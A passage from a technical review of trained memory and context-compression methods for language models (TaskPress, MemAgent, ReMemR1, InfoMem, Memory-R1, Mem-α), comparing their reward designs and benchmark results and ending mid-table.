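A developer often knows what kind of questions people will ask. *TaskPress* (Park and Hwang, 2026) uses a description of the expected task in place of the question. For a detective story, the description might be an instruction to track physical evidence, suspicious behaviour and alibis. The model processes the description after the document, and TaskPress scores each cache entry by multiplying the attention it receives from the description by the size of its stored value. TaskPress then deletes the description and the low-scoring entries, and the model answers every later question from the remaining entries.

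On 14 LongBench tests with Llama 3.1 8B and 75% of the cache removed, TaskPress almost matched the full cache's average score. However, much of that result comes from TREC, a question-classification test on which TaskPress scored 61.5 and the full cache only 27.0. Without TREC, TaskPress's average falls further below the full cache's.

| Cache | Average of 14 tests | Average without TREC |
|---|---|---|
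| Full | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| TaskPress | 43.1 | 41.7 |
| SnapKV, without the question | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| KVzip | 38.2 | 39.6 |

TaskPress still scores highest among the compressed caches, but by about 2 points instead of 4. The comparison also used the same budget for every head, while Kim and colleagues found that KVzip works better when budgets can differ between heads.

A description helps less when nearly everything in the document fits it. One RULER test fills the text with lookalike entries, and the question that follows is about one of them. With half the cache removed, TaskPress scored 50.0 and KVzip scored 99.8. Park and Hwang attribute this to attention from the description spreading over all the lookalikes, which leaves each with too low a score to stand out.

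TaskPress can also learn its description from question-answering success. A language model drafts several descriptions from sample questions, the system keeps the two that give the most accurate answers on 50 calibration examples, and the language model writes new variants of those. Four rounds of this, starting from ready-made descriptions, changed scores on three question-answering datasets by −0.45 to +3.08 points across two models. Park and Hwang evaluated each improved description only on the task it was optimized for, so these results don't show whether the optimization made the cache less useful for other tasks.

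Park and Hwang tested ordinary descriptions on tasks they weren't written for. With 75% of the cache removed, accuracy on questions about stories was 30.1 with the right description and between 27.9 and 28.3 with descriptions written for four other question-answering datasets. On RULER, using the description for stories lowered the score from 62.2 to 58.7. These losses are modest, but the tests all asked for information from a text. Park and Hwang warn that the loss could be larger if, for example, someone uses a cache prepared for summarizing documents to answer a coding question.

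## MemAgent: notes written with the question in view

An agent that takes notes on a document too long for its context window has to choose what to keep before it has read the later pages, whereas a cache compressor can choose after the model has read the whole text. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to take such notes. The agent sees the question at every step, so it is a question-aware writer.

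### How MemAgent reads

MemAgent cuts a document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step, the model gets the question, its current notes and the next chunk, and writes new notes of up to 1,024 tokens that replace the old ones. It is instructed to add whatever helps answer the question and to keep the relevant details already in the notes. After the last chunk, the same model answers the question from the notes alone. The model never needs a context window of more than about 8,000 tokens, but it can't reopen an earlier chunk. A document of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 steps.

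The model makes 16 attempts at each question, reading the whole document each time, and a rule marks each final answer right (1) or wrong (0). Training uses a variant of DAPO in which an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the 16 attempts. Every token in every set of notes gets its attempt's advantage. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, their tokens get +0.75 and the tokens in the other attempts get −0.25. If a failed attempt recorded the crucial fact in its second set of notes and dropped it in the fifth, both sets get −0.25. Training can separate the good step from the bad one only by averaging over many attempts.

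The training questions come mainly from HotpotQA. Yu and colleagues mixed the articles needed for each question with others to make a set of 200, about 28,000 tokens in total. They discarded questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without any documents, about half of the 80,000 they checked, and trained on 32,768 of the rest. A second stage used 2,560 items of up to 60,000 tokens, including some harder questions about long documents.

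The main test uses 128 new HotpotQA questions and surrounds the evidence with increasing numbers of irrelevant articles. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Qwen2.5-1M models, built for inputs of up to a million tokens, received the full text.

| | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent 14B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| MemAgent 7B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
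| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 61.7 | 51.6 | 0.0 | not tested |

This depends on training as well as chunked reading. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, ran the same procedure with a 3-billion-parameter model before and after training. As the number of articles grew from 50 to 6,400, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 14.1%, and the trained model's from 70.3% to 58.8%.

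The agent can answer a single question from very short notes. When Yu and colleagues planted a detail in 512,000 tokens of text, the 7B agent found it 95.8% of the time with 256-token notes and 96.6% with 1,024-token notes. But the notes are for that question only, so the agent has to read the full text again for the next one. Shi and colleagues found that the 7B agent took about 24 minutes to read 6,400 articles.

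### The director of *Big Stone Gap*

One HotpotQA question asks which part of New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based in. Answering it requires knowing both who directed the film and where that person is based. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with MemAgent's method, and their paper, *MemTrain*, shows the model's notes on this question.

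The first chunk included an article about Adriana Trigiani, an author and film director based in Greenwich Village, but didn't mention *Big Stone Gap*. The agent noted that the film hadn't come up and that the section's only romantic comedies were two others, and it left Trigiani out of its notes. In the second chunk, the agent read that Trigiani wrote and directed the film. It wrote this down, added that it had no information about where she was based, and gave the final answer "Cannot be determined".

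The notes failed on the question they were written for. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason after only one chunk. The agent knew what it had to find out, but not which facts it would need to get there. When it had to decide what to keep, Trigiani was one film director among dozens of unrelated articles, and her home became relevant only through a sentence the agent hadn't yet read.

A second version of the model, which had first been trained to recover blanked-out words from its own notes, kept a record of where she lived. It wrote that there was no direct evidence she had directed the film, and then answered correctly. Yu and colleagues also print a successful run on this question by their 14B agent, but both articles were in the same chunk, so the problem did not arise.

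The failed run may come from a weaker agent than the original. Li, Xing and colleagues trained with batches of 32 questions instead of 256, and their 7B MemAgent scored 41.4% at 896,000 tokens, compared with 74.2% for Yu and colleagues' version. But the original also drops facts it later needs. Yu and colleagues print another run, in which the question asks for the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. The agent read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother, wrote that this was "not directly relevant", and dropped it. It later read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, and failed to answer.

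Keeping everything that might matter can leave too little room for the answer. In another example, the question was where Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. The agent did not know which company that was, so it collected the headquarters of pizza chains, a tour operator and many others. By the time it reached Tata Consultancy Services, the right company, its notes were nearly full. It added the entry at the end, and the length limit cut the entry off before the word "Mumbai". In later notes, the agent listed another company's headquarters as Tata's.

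It is harder to say how often the order of the evidence causes failure. Yu and colleagues placed the key articles at different points in the document, including one group at the start and the other at the end, and accuracy hardly changed. That test varied the distance between the facts but not their order. Shi and colleagues placed the facts in the reverse of the order the reasoning needs, more than half the document apart. MemAgent's accuracy dropped sharply, though they plot the results without giving exact values.

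In the headline results, the 7B agent scores 71.9% at 3.5 million tokens, where two articles rarely share a chunk. If every question needed its two facts in sequence, random shuffling would put them in the wrong order for about half the questions. Even if the agent answered all the other questions correctly, it would have to answer roughly 44% of these to reach that score. So it probably keeps many facts just because they might be relevant.

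### Asking the question after the reading

In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) tested the released 14B MemAgent as a baseline for their own note-writing system. They gave MemAgent a description of the task instead of the question, let it read every chunk, and then had it answer questions from its notes. The comparison model, Qwen3-32B, had the text itself in its context. In the three classification tests, the text consists of labelled examples, and each question is a new example to label.

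| Test | MemAgent's score | Tokens of notes | Long-context model's score | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.091 | 790 | 0.742 | 10,600 |
| HotpotQA | 0.140 | 760 | 0.852 | 9,700 |
| PerLTQA (personal histories) | 0.052 | 290 | 0.605 | 13,100 |
| TREC-C (6 labels) | 0.562 | 1,240 | 0.623 | 3,900 |
| NLU (68 labels) | 0.290 | 990 | 0.708 | 6,100 |
| PubMed (5 labels) | 0.343 | 940 | 0.533 | 16,700 |
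| BookSum (chapter summaries) | 0.103 | 590 | 0.052 | 15,400 |
| Average as published | 0.236 | 840 | 0.588 | 10,800 |

The seven MemAgent scores actually average 0.226, a discrepancy too small to matter here.

These figures overstate the effect of MemAgent's training. Its notes averaged under 1,000 tokens, while the other model had about 10,800 tokens. Each SQuAD text came with about 97 questions, which left about 8 tokens of notes per question, too few for any writer to do well. The readers also differ, since MemAgent answered from its own notes and the long-context model has more than twice as many parameters. Wang and colleagues didn't run an untrained model under the same procedure and note limit, so the test can't show whether training made the notes worse.

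Comparing the two papers removes some of these differences. Yu and colleagues' 14B agent correctly answered 80% to 82% of HotpotQA questions at 7,000 to 14,000 tokens with the question in view, while the released 14B agent correctly answered 14% at 9,700 tokens without the question in view. Both agents answered from their own notes, and the papers used the same question source and standard for a correct answer. Their chunk sizes and selections of questions differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 65 points. Most of the gap probably comes from hiding the question.

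Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the notes had to serve about 17 unknown questions instead of one. But the agent also left space unused. It wrote only 290 tokens of notes on personal histories of 13,100 tokens, then faced about 100 questions on those histories. In training, it always had a specific question to take notes for. Given only a general description, it may have treated most of the text as irrelevant, though Wang and colleagues don't print the notes that would show this.

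MemAgent came closest to the long-context model, or beat it, on tasks where the description contains most of what the agent needs to know to write its notes. For example, sorting questions into six types takes only a few rules, and a request for a summary is the whole question. The agent fell far behind when it had 68 labels to learn. On a second set of tests with much longer texts, it averaged 0.198, while the long-context model averaged 0.461 despite seeing only the last 32,000 tokens of each text.

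Yu and colleagues also tested the trained writer on a new kind of task, summarizing government reports, with the request in view. The 14B agent's summaries had an average ROUGE recall of 21.8, compared with 19.0 for the original model reading the full text. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned general memory skills. However, ROUGE recall favours longer summaries, and they report no summarization scores for the untrained model using the same chunked reading.

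Results on harder questions are much worse. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) tested the 14B agent on Loong, a benchmark of questions over collections of documents. The agent got 42.1% right when it had to locate one fact, but 0.6% when it had to follow a chain of evidence and 1.0% when it had to group evidence from many documents. On CorpusQA, where an answer can draw on hundreds of documents, it scored 7.9%. ReadAgent, which takes notes without seeing the question, scored 37.2%, but it ran on a newer and larger model, so the difference isn't all due to the notes.

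### ReMemR1 and the words of the answer

Shi and colleagues' own system, ReMemR1, makes two changes to MemAgent. The first is a callback, in which the agent writes a short search query along with its notes and, at the next step, gets back the earlier set of notes that shares the most words with that query. The search covers old notes, not the original text, so it cannot recover a fact that the agent never wrote down.

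The other change is a reward at every step, in addition to the reward for the final answer. Its main part is

memory reward at step t = recall(notes t) − recall(notes t−1),

where recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the notes. For the *Big Stone Gap* question, the reference answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City". An agent that recorded Trigiani's home in those words after the first chunk would get +1 immediately, and one that later dropped all of them would get −1. The scoring rule can do this because it has the answer, and the hope is that the agent learns to keep such facts when nobody has the answer yet.

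The film's credit, "written and directed by Adriana Trigiani", gets no reward under this rule because it contains none of the answer's words. Only the final-answer reward gives the agent a reason to keep it. The memory rewards from all the steps add up to the recall of the final notes, so they reflect when the agent gained or lost the answer's words but give it no reason to keep anything else. The step reward also includes smaller terms for useful callbacks and correct formatting. The final-answer reward has a weight of 0.8 and the step rewards 0.2.

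With a 7B model, ReMemR1 and MemAgent scored nearly the same on HotpotQA when given 50 articles (82.3% and 81.8%), but ReMemR1 led 80.8% to 75.8% when given 6,400. ReMemR1 also led 50.3% to 44.7% with 6,400 articles on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset that neither had trained on.

The callback and the new reward both seem to help. In the 3B version with 6,400 HotpotQA articles, MemAgent scored 58.8%, ReMemR1 with only the final-answer reward scored 63.3%, and full ReMemR1 scored 66.1%. The gap between the last two scores is three or four questions out of 128. Raising the weight of the step rewards to 0.8 lowered accuracy to 52.0%, so rewarding notes for containing the answer's words is a poor substitute for rewarding correct answers.

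Shi and colleagues illustrate the callback with a question about which of two film directors died first. MemAgent read Stuart Paton's date of death before learning that he had directed one of the films, dropped the date, and answered wrongly. ReMemR1 answered correctly because it took better notes. Its printed notes contain Paton's dates from the first step to the last, so the callback had nothing to restore. The callback can also fail. In two unsuccessful runs, the agent searched its notes for "who's the president of the United States?", the example query in its instructions.

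### InfoMem and the probability of the answer

Matching words is a crude test, since notes can contain the right words in the wrong connection. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, instead measure how much the final notes raise the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. If x is the question, M the notes and y the reference answer, with |y| tokens, then

gain = [ log P(y | x, M) − log P(y | x, no notes) ] / |y|.

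Only attempts that end in a correct answer get this reward, because a failed attempt may have had good notes and used them badly. The method normalizes the gains of the successful attempts at a question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies them by 0.2 and adds them to the outcome reward. If two attempts succeed with gains of 2.2 and 1.7, the normalized gains are +1 and −1, so the rewards are 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each. The probability without notes is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when at least two attempts succeed, and the reward in effect ranks their notes by how probable they make the answer.

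Like EffComp's small reward for brevity, this also lets the agent learn from questions it always gets right.

Han and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 of MemAgent's HotpotQA items and tested it on other tasks, always with the question in view. Scores are percentages.

| Training | CorpusQA | LongMemEval | RULER questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Final answer only | 16.4 | 10.0 | 34.7 |
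| InfoMem | 19.5 | 12.8 | 36.8 |
| ReMemR1 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |

On a fourth test, which requires finding several planted items, every version scored below 0.3%.

Training on HotpotQA answers improved the writer on all three tasks in the table, and InfoMem improved it further. ReMemR1's collapse on CorpusQA is more likely due to the small model and short training than to rewarding the answer's words. ReMemR1 also has to write its notes and queries in a strict format, which Shi and colleagues' larger 3B model initially failed to follow in about 40% of steps.

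### Do these rewards narrow the notes further?

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested the same notes on a second question, so we can only infer the effect on reuse from the reward formulas.

InfoMem probably does narrow the notes. One set of notes might give only Trigiani's film and her home, while another adds a fair account of five other people and where they live. If both lead to the right answer, an outcome reward scores them equally. InfoMem gives a higher reward to the set that makes the reference answer more probable, which will usually be the shorter one, since the other five places draw probability away from the answer. Han and colleagues want the reward to separate focused evidence from redundant or distracting text, but a fact needed only for a later question also counts as a distraction. Notes that only stated the answer might score best. Han and colleagues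 checked that the gain is higher for genuine passages than for copies with the crucial facts altered, but not that it is higher for evidence than for a bare answer.

The case against ReMemR1 is weaker. Its memory reward doesn't fall when the notes contain other material, so the agent has no incentive to remove anything until space runs out. The memory reward could even encourage the agent to list many possible answers, as Cmprsr's writer did under a correctness reward, although the final-answer reward limits this.

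The extra narrowing may hardly matter to someone who wants to reuse the notes themselves, because MemAgent's notes already leave out most of what doesn't seem relevant to the question. Han and colleagues' results are encouraging about the effect on the trained writer, which can produce narrower notes for each question and still get better at taking notes for new ones.

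## Memory-R1 and two experiments that varied the training data

Unlike MemAgent, which is given the question before it takes notes, the note-writing model in Memory-R1 chooses what to store before any question arrives. Its choices therefore depend much more on what it learned from its training questions.

### How Memory-R1 edits its notes

Memory-R1 keeps its notes on a long conversation as a list of short entries. After each turn, a language model extracts the facts worth remembering and looks up related entries. For each fact, the memory manager, which is the trained writer, then adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or changes nothing. When a question comes, a search retrieves the 30 most similar entries for each speaker, 60 in total. The answer agent, which is the reader, picks out the relevant ones and replies.

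Yan and colleagues trained the manager on conversation turns paired with the questions that depend on them. For each turn, GPT-4o-mini first built a list of entries from the preceding turns. The manager then edited that list and received the exact-match reward if the frozen answer agent answered correctly. The reward included no penalty for length.

The list also has no size limit, so unlike the contract writer, this manager doesn't have to drop one fact to keep another. Entries compete only for the 60 places in the search results, and a fact that no training question needs can stay in the list with little effect on the score. The reward does less to prevent careless deletion, because deleting an entry lowers the score only if a question linked to that turn needs it.

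The paper's two examples suggest that training made the manager delete less. In the first, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction, deleted both entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated an entry to mention both dogs. In the second, Joanna says she is allergic to turtles and cockroaches. The untrained manager deleted the records of her wider allergies and her fondness for turtles, while the trained one kept both and added the new allergies. Merging facts instead of overwriting them would help with almost any later question, but two chosen examples can't show how often the trained manager does this.

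### Scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval

The 152 training questions are about a tenth of LoCoMo, and another 1,307 form the test set. The table gives results with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

| System | Token F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, the same four operations without training | 30.41 | 45.68 |
| Memory-R1's design, trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.81 | 58.76 |
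| Memory-R1, trained with GRPO | 45.02 | 62.74 |

Imitating GPT-5 achieved about 85% of the F1 gain over Mem0, so most of that gain doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers. *Memory-R1* also gives scores by question type, but the follow-up *Memory-R2* reprints them under different type names, so the breakdown is unreliable.

Without further training, the system also improved on Multi-Session Chat, another set of conversations, and on LongMemEval, where F1 rose from 31.3 to 45.2. The largest gain on LongMemEval was on questions that combine several sessions, where the score rose from 20.8 to 50.0. The score on questions about facts that had changed over time rose only from 36.0 to 38.5.

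The conversations are new, but the kind of task is the same, since all three benchmarks ask for short answers about what people said. Yan and colleagues also used the "oracle" version of LongMemEval, which supplies only the sessions needed for each question. It tests whether the system can combine and update facts, but hardly tests whether the writer can choose what to keep from a long history.

### How much of the gain belongs to the writer

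Memory-R1's published scores come from a trained manager and a trained answer agent working together. Yan and colleagues describe their tests of the separate parts only briefly. The most natural reading of those tests, again with Llama, is as follows.

| Trained parts | Token F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.73 | 47.82 |
| Manager | 33.05 | 59.91 |
| Manager and answer agent | 45.02 | 62.74 |

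Training the manager accounts for about a third of the rise in F1 but about four fifths of the rise in answers judged correct. The shares probably differ because the answer agent learned to give short answers, which score higher on F1.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Yan and colleagues trained the answer agent with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, using either exact match or the judge's verdict as the reward. Exact match gave an F1 of 41.05 with 57.54% of answers judged correct, while the judge's verdict gave 33.69 and 63.58%. When asked whether John and James studied together, the agent trained on exact match answered "Yes", and the one trained on the judge's verdict wrote a long sentence beginning with "Yes". In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, training both parts raised F1 from 29.36 to 41.31, but the share judged correct fell from 58.38% to 57.46%, so the F1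 gain is a misleading measure of whether the notes improved.

The gain from training the answer agent depends on which model writes the notes. Training raised the share of answers judged correct by 5.05 points when a Llama manager wrote them and by 15.76 points when GPT-4o-mini did. The note-writer's contribution therefore can't be isolated by subtracting a fixed amount for the answer agent.

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of the writer in *Memory-R2*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to extract facts and to edit the list, and kept the reader frozen throughout. They chose the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as the reader because a weak reader's mistakes would make good notes look bad. The training data came from two LoCoMo conversations.

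With GPT-OSS as the reader, training the writer raised F1 on LoCoMo from 30.6 to 49.7. With an untrained 7B reader that wasn't used in the writer's training, F1 rose from 26.4 to 45.2. The gains are almost equal, so the writer hadn't simply adapted to one reader. The researchers also checked the trained writer's notes directly and found that they lacked 6.7% of the evidence the questions required.

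The trained writer also did better than the untrained one on the LongMemEval, Multi-Session Chat and MemBench benchmarks. On the oracle version of LongMemEval, the paper reports a rise from 27.88 to 50.60, but the second figure is identical to the system's headline LoCoMo score and may be a copying error. These results are good evidence that a writer trained on a few hundred questions can take better notes on new conversations and for new readers, but weak evidence about uses that need something other than short answers.

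Other researchers doubt that a question-answering reward is enough. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *DeltaMem* that Memory-R1's questions can't cover every entry in the memory. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *CMI-Mem* that a second reward, for recording new information, raised a writer's LongMemEval score from 56.5 to 67.0, though that reward alone gave only 45.0. Changing only the questions is a more direct test of how much they matter.

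### Training on LoCoMo, LongMemEval or both

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (May 2026), the first experiment of this kind, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from LoCoMo, LongMemEval or both. The researchers trained only the answer agent. Fixed rules built the memory by storing turns of more than five words, up to 200 per conversation.

| Training questions | Number | F1 on LoCoMo | F1 on LongMemEval |
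|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.119 | 0.141 |
| LoCoMo | 152 | 0.123 | 0.147 |
| LongMemEval | 60 | 0.120 | 0.151 |
| Both | 212 | 0.131 | 0.155 |

The model trained on the mixed set scored highest on both benchmarks, but it beat the untrained model by only 0.012 and 0.014. The mixed set also had the most questions and training steps, about 106 steps compared with 76 for LoCoMo and 45 for LongMemEval, so variety may not explain the higher scores. Ratings from a judge model, on a scale of 1 to 5, didn't confirm the advantage. On LoCoMo, the mixed version scored 3.22 and the untrained model 3.27.

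The paper's main claim is that the training data affects scores on individual question types more than the overall score, but it doesn't claim that the differences by type are statistically robust. Scores on small groups of questions vary more by chance than the overall average, so noise alone would produce larger differences by type.

The LoCoMo breakdown also has an error. The scores for each question type, weighted by the number of questions of that type, should average to the overall score, but they do not.

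| Column in the breakdown | Weighted average | Overall score reported |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| LoCoMo | 0.131 | 0.123 |
| Both | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| LongMemEval | 0.123 | 0.120 |

The table's columns look mislabelled. The column headed LoCoMo matches the overall score for the mixed set, and the column headed "both" matches the score for LongMemEval. The columns for no training and for LongMemEval are identical in every row. The table therefore can't support any conclusion about LoCoMo question types.

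The LongMemEval breakdown does agree with the overall scores. The researchers point out that training on LongMemEval alone gave the best result on questions about time, 0.202 compared with 0.194 for the untrained model. In one of their examples, the question was how many days passed between two events, and the correct answer was 24 days. The untrained model replied that it couldn't determine the number of days, and the trained model said approximately 33 days. Both replies share the word "days" with the correct answer, so by the usual F1 calculation the refusal scores about 0.17 and the wrong guess scores 0.20. A greater willingness to guess could therefore account for the whole gain of 0.008.

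Changing the rules for building the memory had a larger effect. In the first version of the mixed run, about half of the stored entries were long, generic replies from the chat assistant. Discarding assistant replies of more than 40 words raised the average F1 during training from 0.159 to 0.194. This filter acts as a crude question-agnostic writer. The researchers justified it by saying that the replies contained nothing useful for questions about the user. But LongMemEval also includes questions about what the assistant said, so the filter probably removes some of the answers. The paper doesn't compare test scores with and without the filter.

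### The Memory-Gym comparison

The differences were much larger in the second experiment. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, built a memory system that never discards the original text. One component, the Memorizer, files the full history in folders and writes short summaries for navigation. When a question arrives, another component, the Researcher, searches the folders, reads the files that look promising and assembles a short context for the model that answers.

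They also created a training set called Memory-Gym, with 16,794 tasks of nine types. Some tasks require finding a single fact, some require connecting facts from several places, and others require summarizing, such as describing how a character's situation changes over a book. The material includes web pages, novels, conversations, news, academic papers and government reports.

To compare training sources, Yan, Li and colleagues changed only the examples used to train the Researcher. MemAgent's data consist mainly of HotpotQA questions, and Memory-R1's come from LoCoMo. In every case, the Researcher learned by imitating example searches, without any reward.

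| Researcher's training data | LongMemEval | NarrativeQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.80 | 34.98 | 45.44 |
| MemAgent's | 55.20 | 31.98 | 54.53 |
| Memory-R1's | 57.20 | 32.42 | 49.81 |
| Memory-Gym, single facts only | 58.80 | 34.40 | 50.45 |
| Memory-Gym, connected facts only | 57.60 | 37.42 | 51.96 |
| Memory-Gym, summaries only | 59.80 | 40.94 | 50.86 |
| Memory-Gym, all tasks | 60.20 | 41.59 | 52.08 |

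Training on MemAgent's data gave the best HotpotQA score but made the Researcher worse at questions about stories than it was without training. Memory-R1's data had a similar effect on NarrativeQA. The full Memory-Gym mix improved all three scores, but its HotpotQA score was about 2.5 points lower than with the specialized data.

When the researchers ran the finished system three times, its scores had standard deviations of 1.2 points on NarrativeQA and 1.3 on HotpotQA. If scores varied as much in this comparison, chance could explain the 3-point drop on NarrativeQA, but not the 9-point rise on HotpotQA or the gap of almost 10 points on NarrativeQA between MemAgent's data and the full mix.

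The novels in Memory-Gym resemble NarrativeQA's stories, so familiar material could explain some of the improvement on NarrativeQA. But training on single facts left the NarrativeQA score almost unchanged, while training on summaries produced nearly the full gain. This suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, assuming each task type drew on all the sources. A Researcher that has practised collecting evidence from many parts of a book may search a story more thoroughly, even when the answer is only a few words.

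The varied training also helped with material that Memory-Gym doesn't contain. On LongCodeQA, a test of questions about code, accuracy rose from 54.08% to 65.67% after imitation training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.54%. The reward was the share of relevant source passages that the Researcher found, so it didn't depend on the final answer.

### From searching to writing

The Memorizer stayed the same in all these runs, so the comparison shows how training data changes the Researcher, which already knows the question and can still access the whole text. Training on MemAgent's data seems to have given the Researcher habits that work well on encyclopedia articles but badly on stories. This is the learned kind of narrowing described earlier.

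A writer could learn equally narrow habits, and the consequences would probably be worse, because a passage left out of the notes is lost to later questions, whereas one the Researcher overlooks is still available. The damage would depend on the budget, since a writer with room to spare, like Memory-R1's manager, might store the passage anyway.

That is an inference, because neither experiment trained a writer on different sets of questions. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* explicitly leaves open the effect on a trained memory manager, and Yan, Li and colleagues didn't study training the Memorizer.

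When the original text remained available, the Memorizer's quality had little effect on LoCoMo scores. Replacing its 4-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.5 raised F1 only from 52.09 to 52.62, and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered it to 51.30. For a developer who can store the full history and search it for every question, the choice of training questions probably matters more for the component that searches than for the one that writes the notes.

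## Mem-α: a memory bank graded on several task types under a length penalty

Mem-α trains its writer on several kinds of task at once, including classification, summarization and factual questions. Wang and colleagues also penalized the writer for the length of its notes and varied the penalty, so their experiments show what a trained writer drops first as the penalty rises.

### A paragraph and two lists

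The writer, a Qwen3-4B model, reads a text in chunks without seeing the questions about it. It stores notes in three memories. Core memory is a single paragraph of at most 512 tokens, which the writer can change only by rewriting it in full. Semantic memory is a list of facts, and episodic memory is a list of events with their times. The writer can insert, update and delete entries in these two lists, which have no size limit.

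After the last chunk, a fixed keyword search selects entries from both lists for each question. A frozen Qwen3-32B then answers from those entries and the core paragraph, which it always receives.

Each writing step t earns

reward(t) = answers + valid calls(t) + β × compression + γ × content(t).

- "Answers" is the score on all the questions about the text, and every step shares it.
- "Valid calls" is the share of the step's memory operations that ran without an error.
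- "Compression" is 1 − (length of the notes / length of the text).
- "Content" is the share of operations that a judge model accepts as suitable for that type of memory. The judge checks, for example, that an event has a time, but not whether it is worth remembering.

The standard setting in the ablations is β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. Setting γ to zero lowered the average score from about 0.62 to 0.543.

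The compression reward depends on the length of the text. Deleting 100 tokens of notes raises it over four times as much for a 3,900-token text as for a 16,700-token text.

The training set has about 560 texts from eight datasets. SQuAD, HotpotQA, PerLTQA and LongMemEval contain factual questions. TREC-Coarse, NLU and PubMed are the same labelling tasks that MemAgent was given, with numbers as labels. The BookSum task is to summarize chapters, and the score is the share of the reference summary's keywords that appear in the answer.

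This division comes from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* by Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025). The benchmark has a fourth category, conflict resolution, in which new information contradicts old. Its test gives the agent a list of contradictory facts and an instruction to believe the newer ones. Wang and colleagues left this category out because they considered the existing tests too artificial. So, apart from any such questions in the LongMemEval portion, the training does little to reward the writer for replacing outdated facts.

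### Raising the price of a token

The table gives scores on held-out texts from the training datasets, with the notes' length in tokens in brackets. It leaves out LongMemEval, which Wang and colleagues used only for training here.

| Task | Length of text | Untrained writer | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10,600 | 0.338 (3,300) | 0.817 (9,700) | 0.786 (10,100) | 0.822 (9,800) | 0.691 (8,800) |
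| HotpotQA | 9,700 | 0.637 (4,800) | 0.853 (8,100) | 0.832 (8,700) | 0.838 (7,800) | 0.810 (8,100) |
| PerLTQA | 13,100 | 0.557 (9,000) | 0.678 (11,700) | 0.659 (11,200) | 0.615 (10,400) | 0.533 (5,200) |
| TREC-Coarse, 6 labels | 3,900 | 0.416 (2,300) | 0.605 (3,700) | 0.666 (4,000) | 0.558 (400) | 0.475 (700) |
| NLU, 68 labels | 6,100 | 0.381 (2,900) | 0.629 (5,400) | 0.658 (6,500) | 0.176 (800) | 0.405 (1,400) |
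| PubMed, 5 labels | 16,700 | 0.281 (4,400) | 0.572 (12,500) | 0.545 (12,300) | 0.401 (400) | 0.455 (1,300) |
| BookSum | 15,400 | 0.130 (900) | 0.183 (4,500) | 0.187 (2,200) | 0.193 (3,000) | 0.201 (1,500) |

At the standard setting, Mem-α hardly compresses anything except the book chapters. Its SQuAD notes are 95% as long as the text, and its notes on TREC-Coarse and NLU are slightly longer than the originals. Training mostly made the model copy more, and its SQuAD notes tripled in length. This length penalty puts little pressure on the model to choose which facts to keep.

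Much of the improvement over the untrained writer may also come from learning to operate the three-part memory. *Fine-Mem* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-4B a single list of notes instead, and the model scored 0.588 on these seven tasks, not far below the trained Mem-α's 0.619.

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 left the SQuAD and HotpotQA notes almost as long as before, and both scores rose slightly. The notes for the classification tasks shrank much more. On NLU they went from 6,500 tokens to 800, and the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176, less than half the untrained writer's score. On PubMed they shrank by 97%, and the score fell by about a quarter. BookSum scores rose a little with every increase in β, perhaps because each chapter has only one question, a request for a summary, and short notes can be enough to answer it.

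Wang and colleagues conclude that a length penalty of 0.05 gives the best balance, and they report average scores of 0.642 with it and 0.630 without it. But the seven scores actually average 0.619 with the penalty and 0.620 without it, so the penalty didn't raise the average. It did halve the length of the BookSum notes without lowering the BookSum score.

### Why the labelled examples went first

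Labelled examples and facts both earned rewards, but facts are harder to replace. A SQuAD text has about 95 questions, spread over many facts. At β = 0.2, halving the notes would raise the compression reward by about 0.1 and could lower the reward for correct answers by about 0.4. Labelled examples overlap, so a tenth example of a label adds little to the first nine, and a short rule can sometimes replace them all. In PubMed, for example, the five numbered labels stand for the parts of a medical abstract, such as methods and results, so five short definitions cover the task.

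Under the retention condition, examples should then be dropped first, and they are in two of the three datasets. The table compares the notes from the β = 0.05 run with those from the β = 0.2 run, with the length penalty for both computed at β = 0.2.

| Task | Change in answer score | Change in compression reward | Total |
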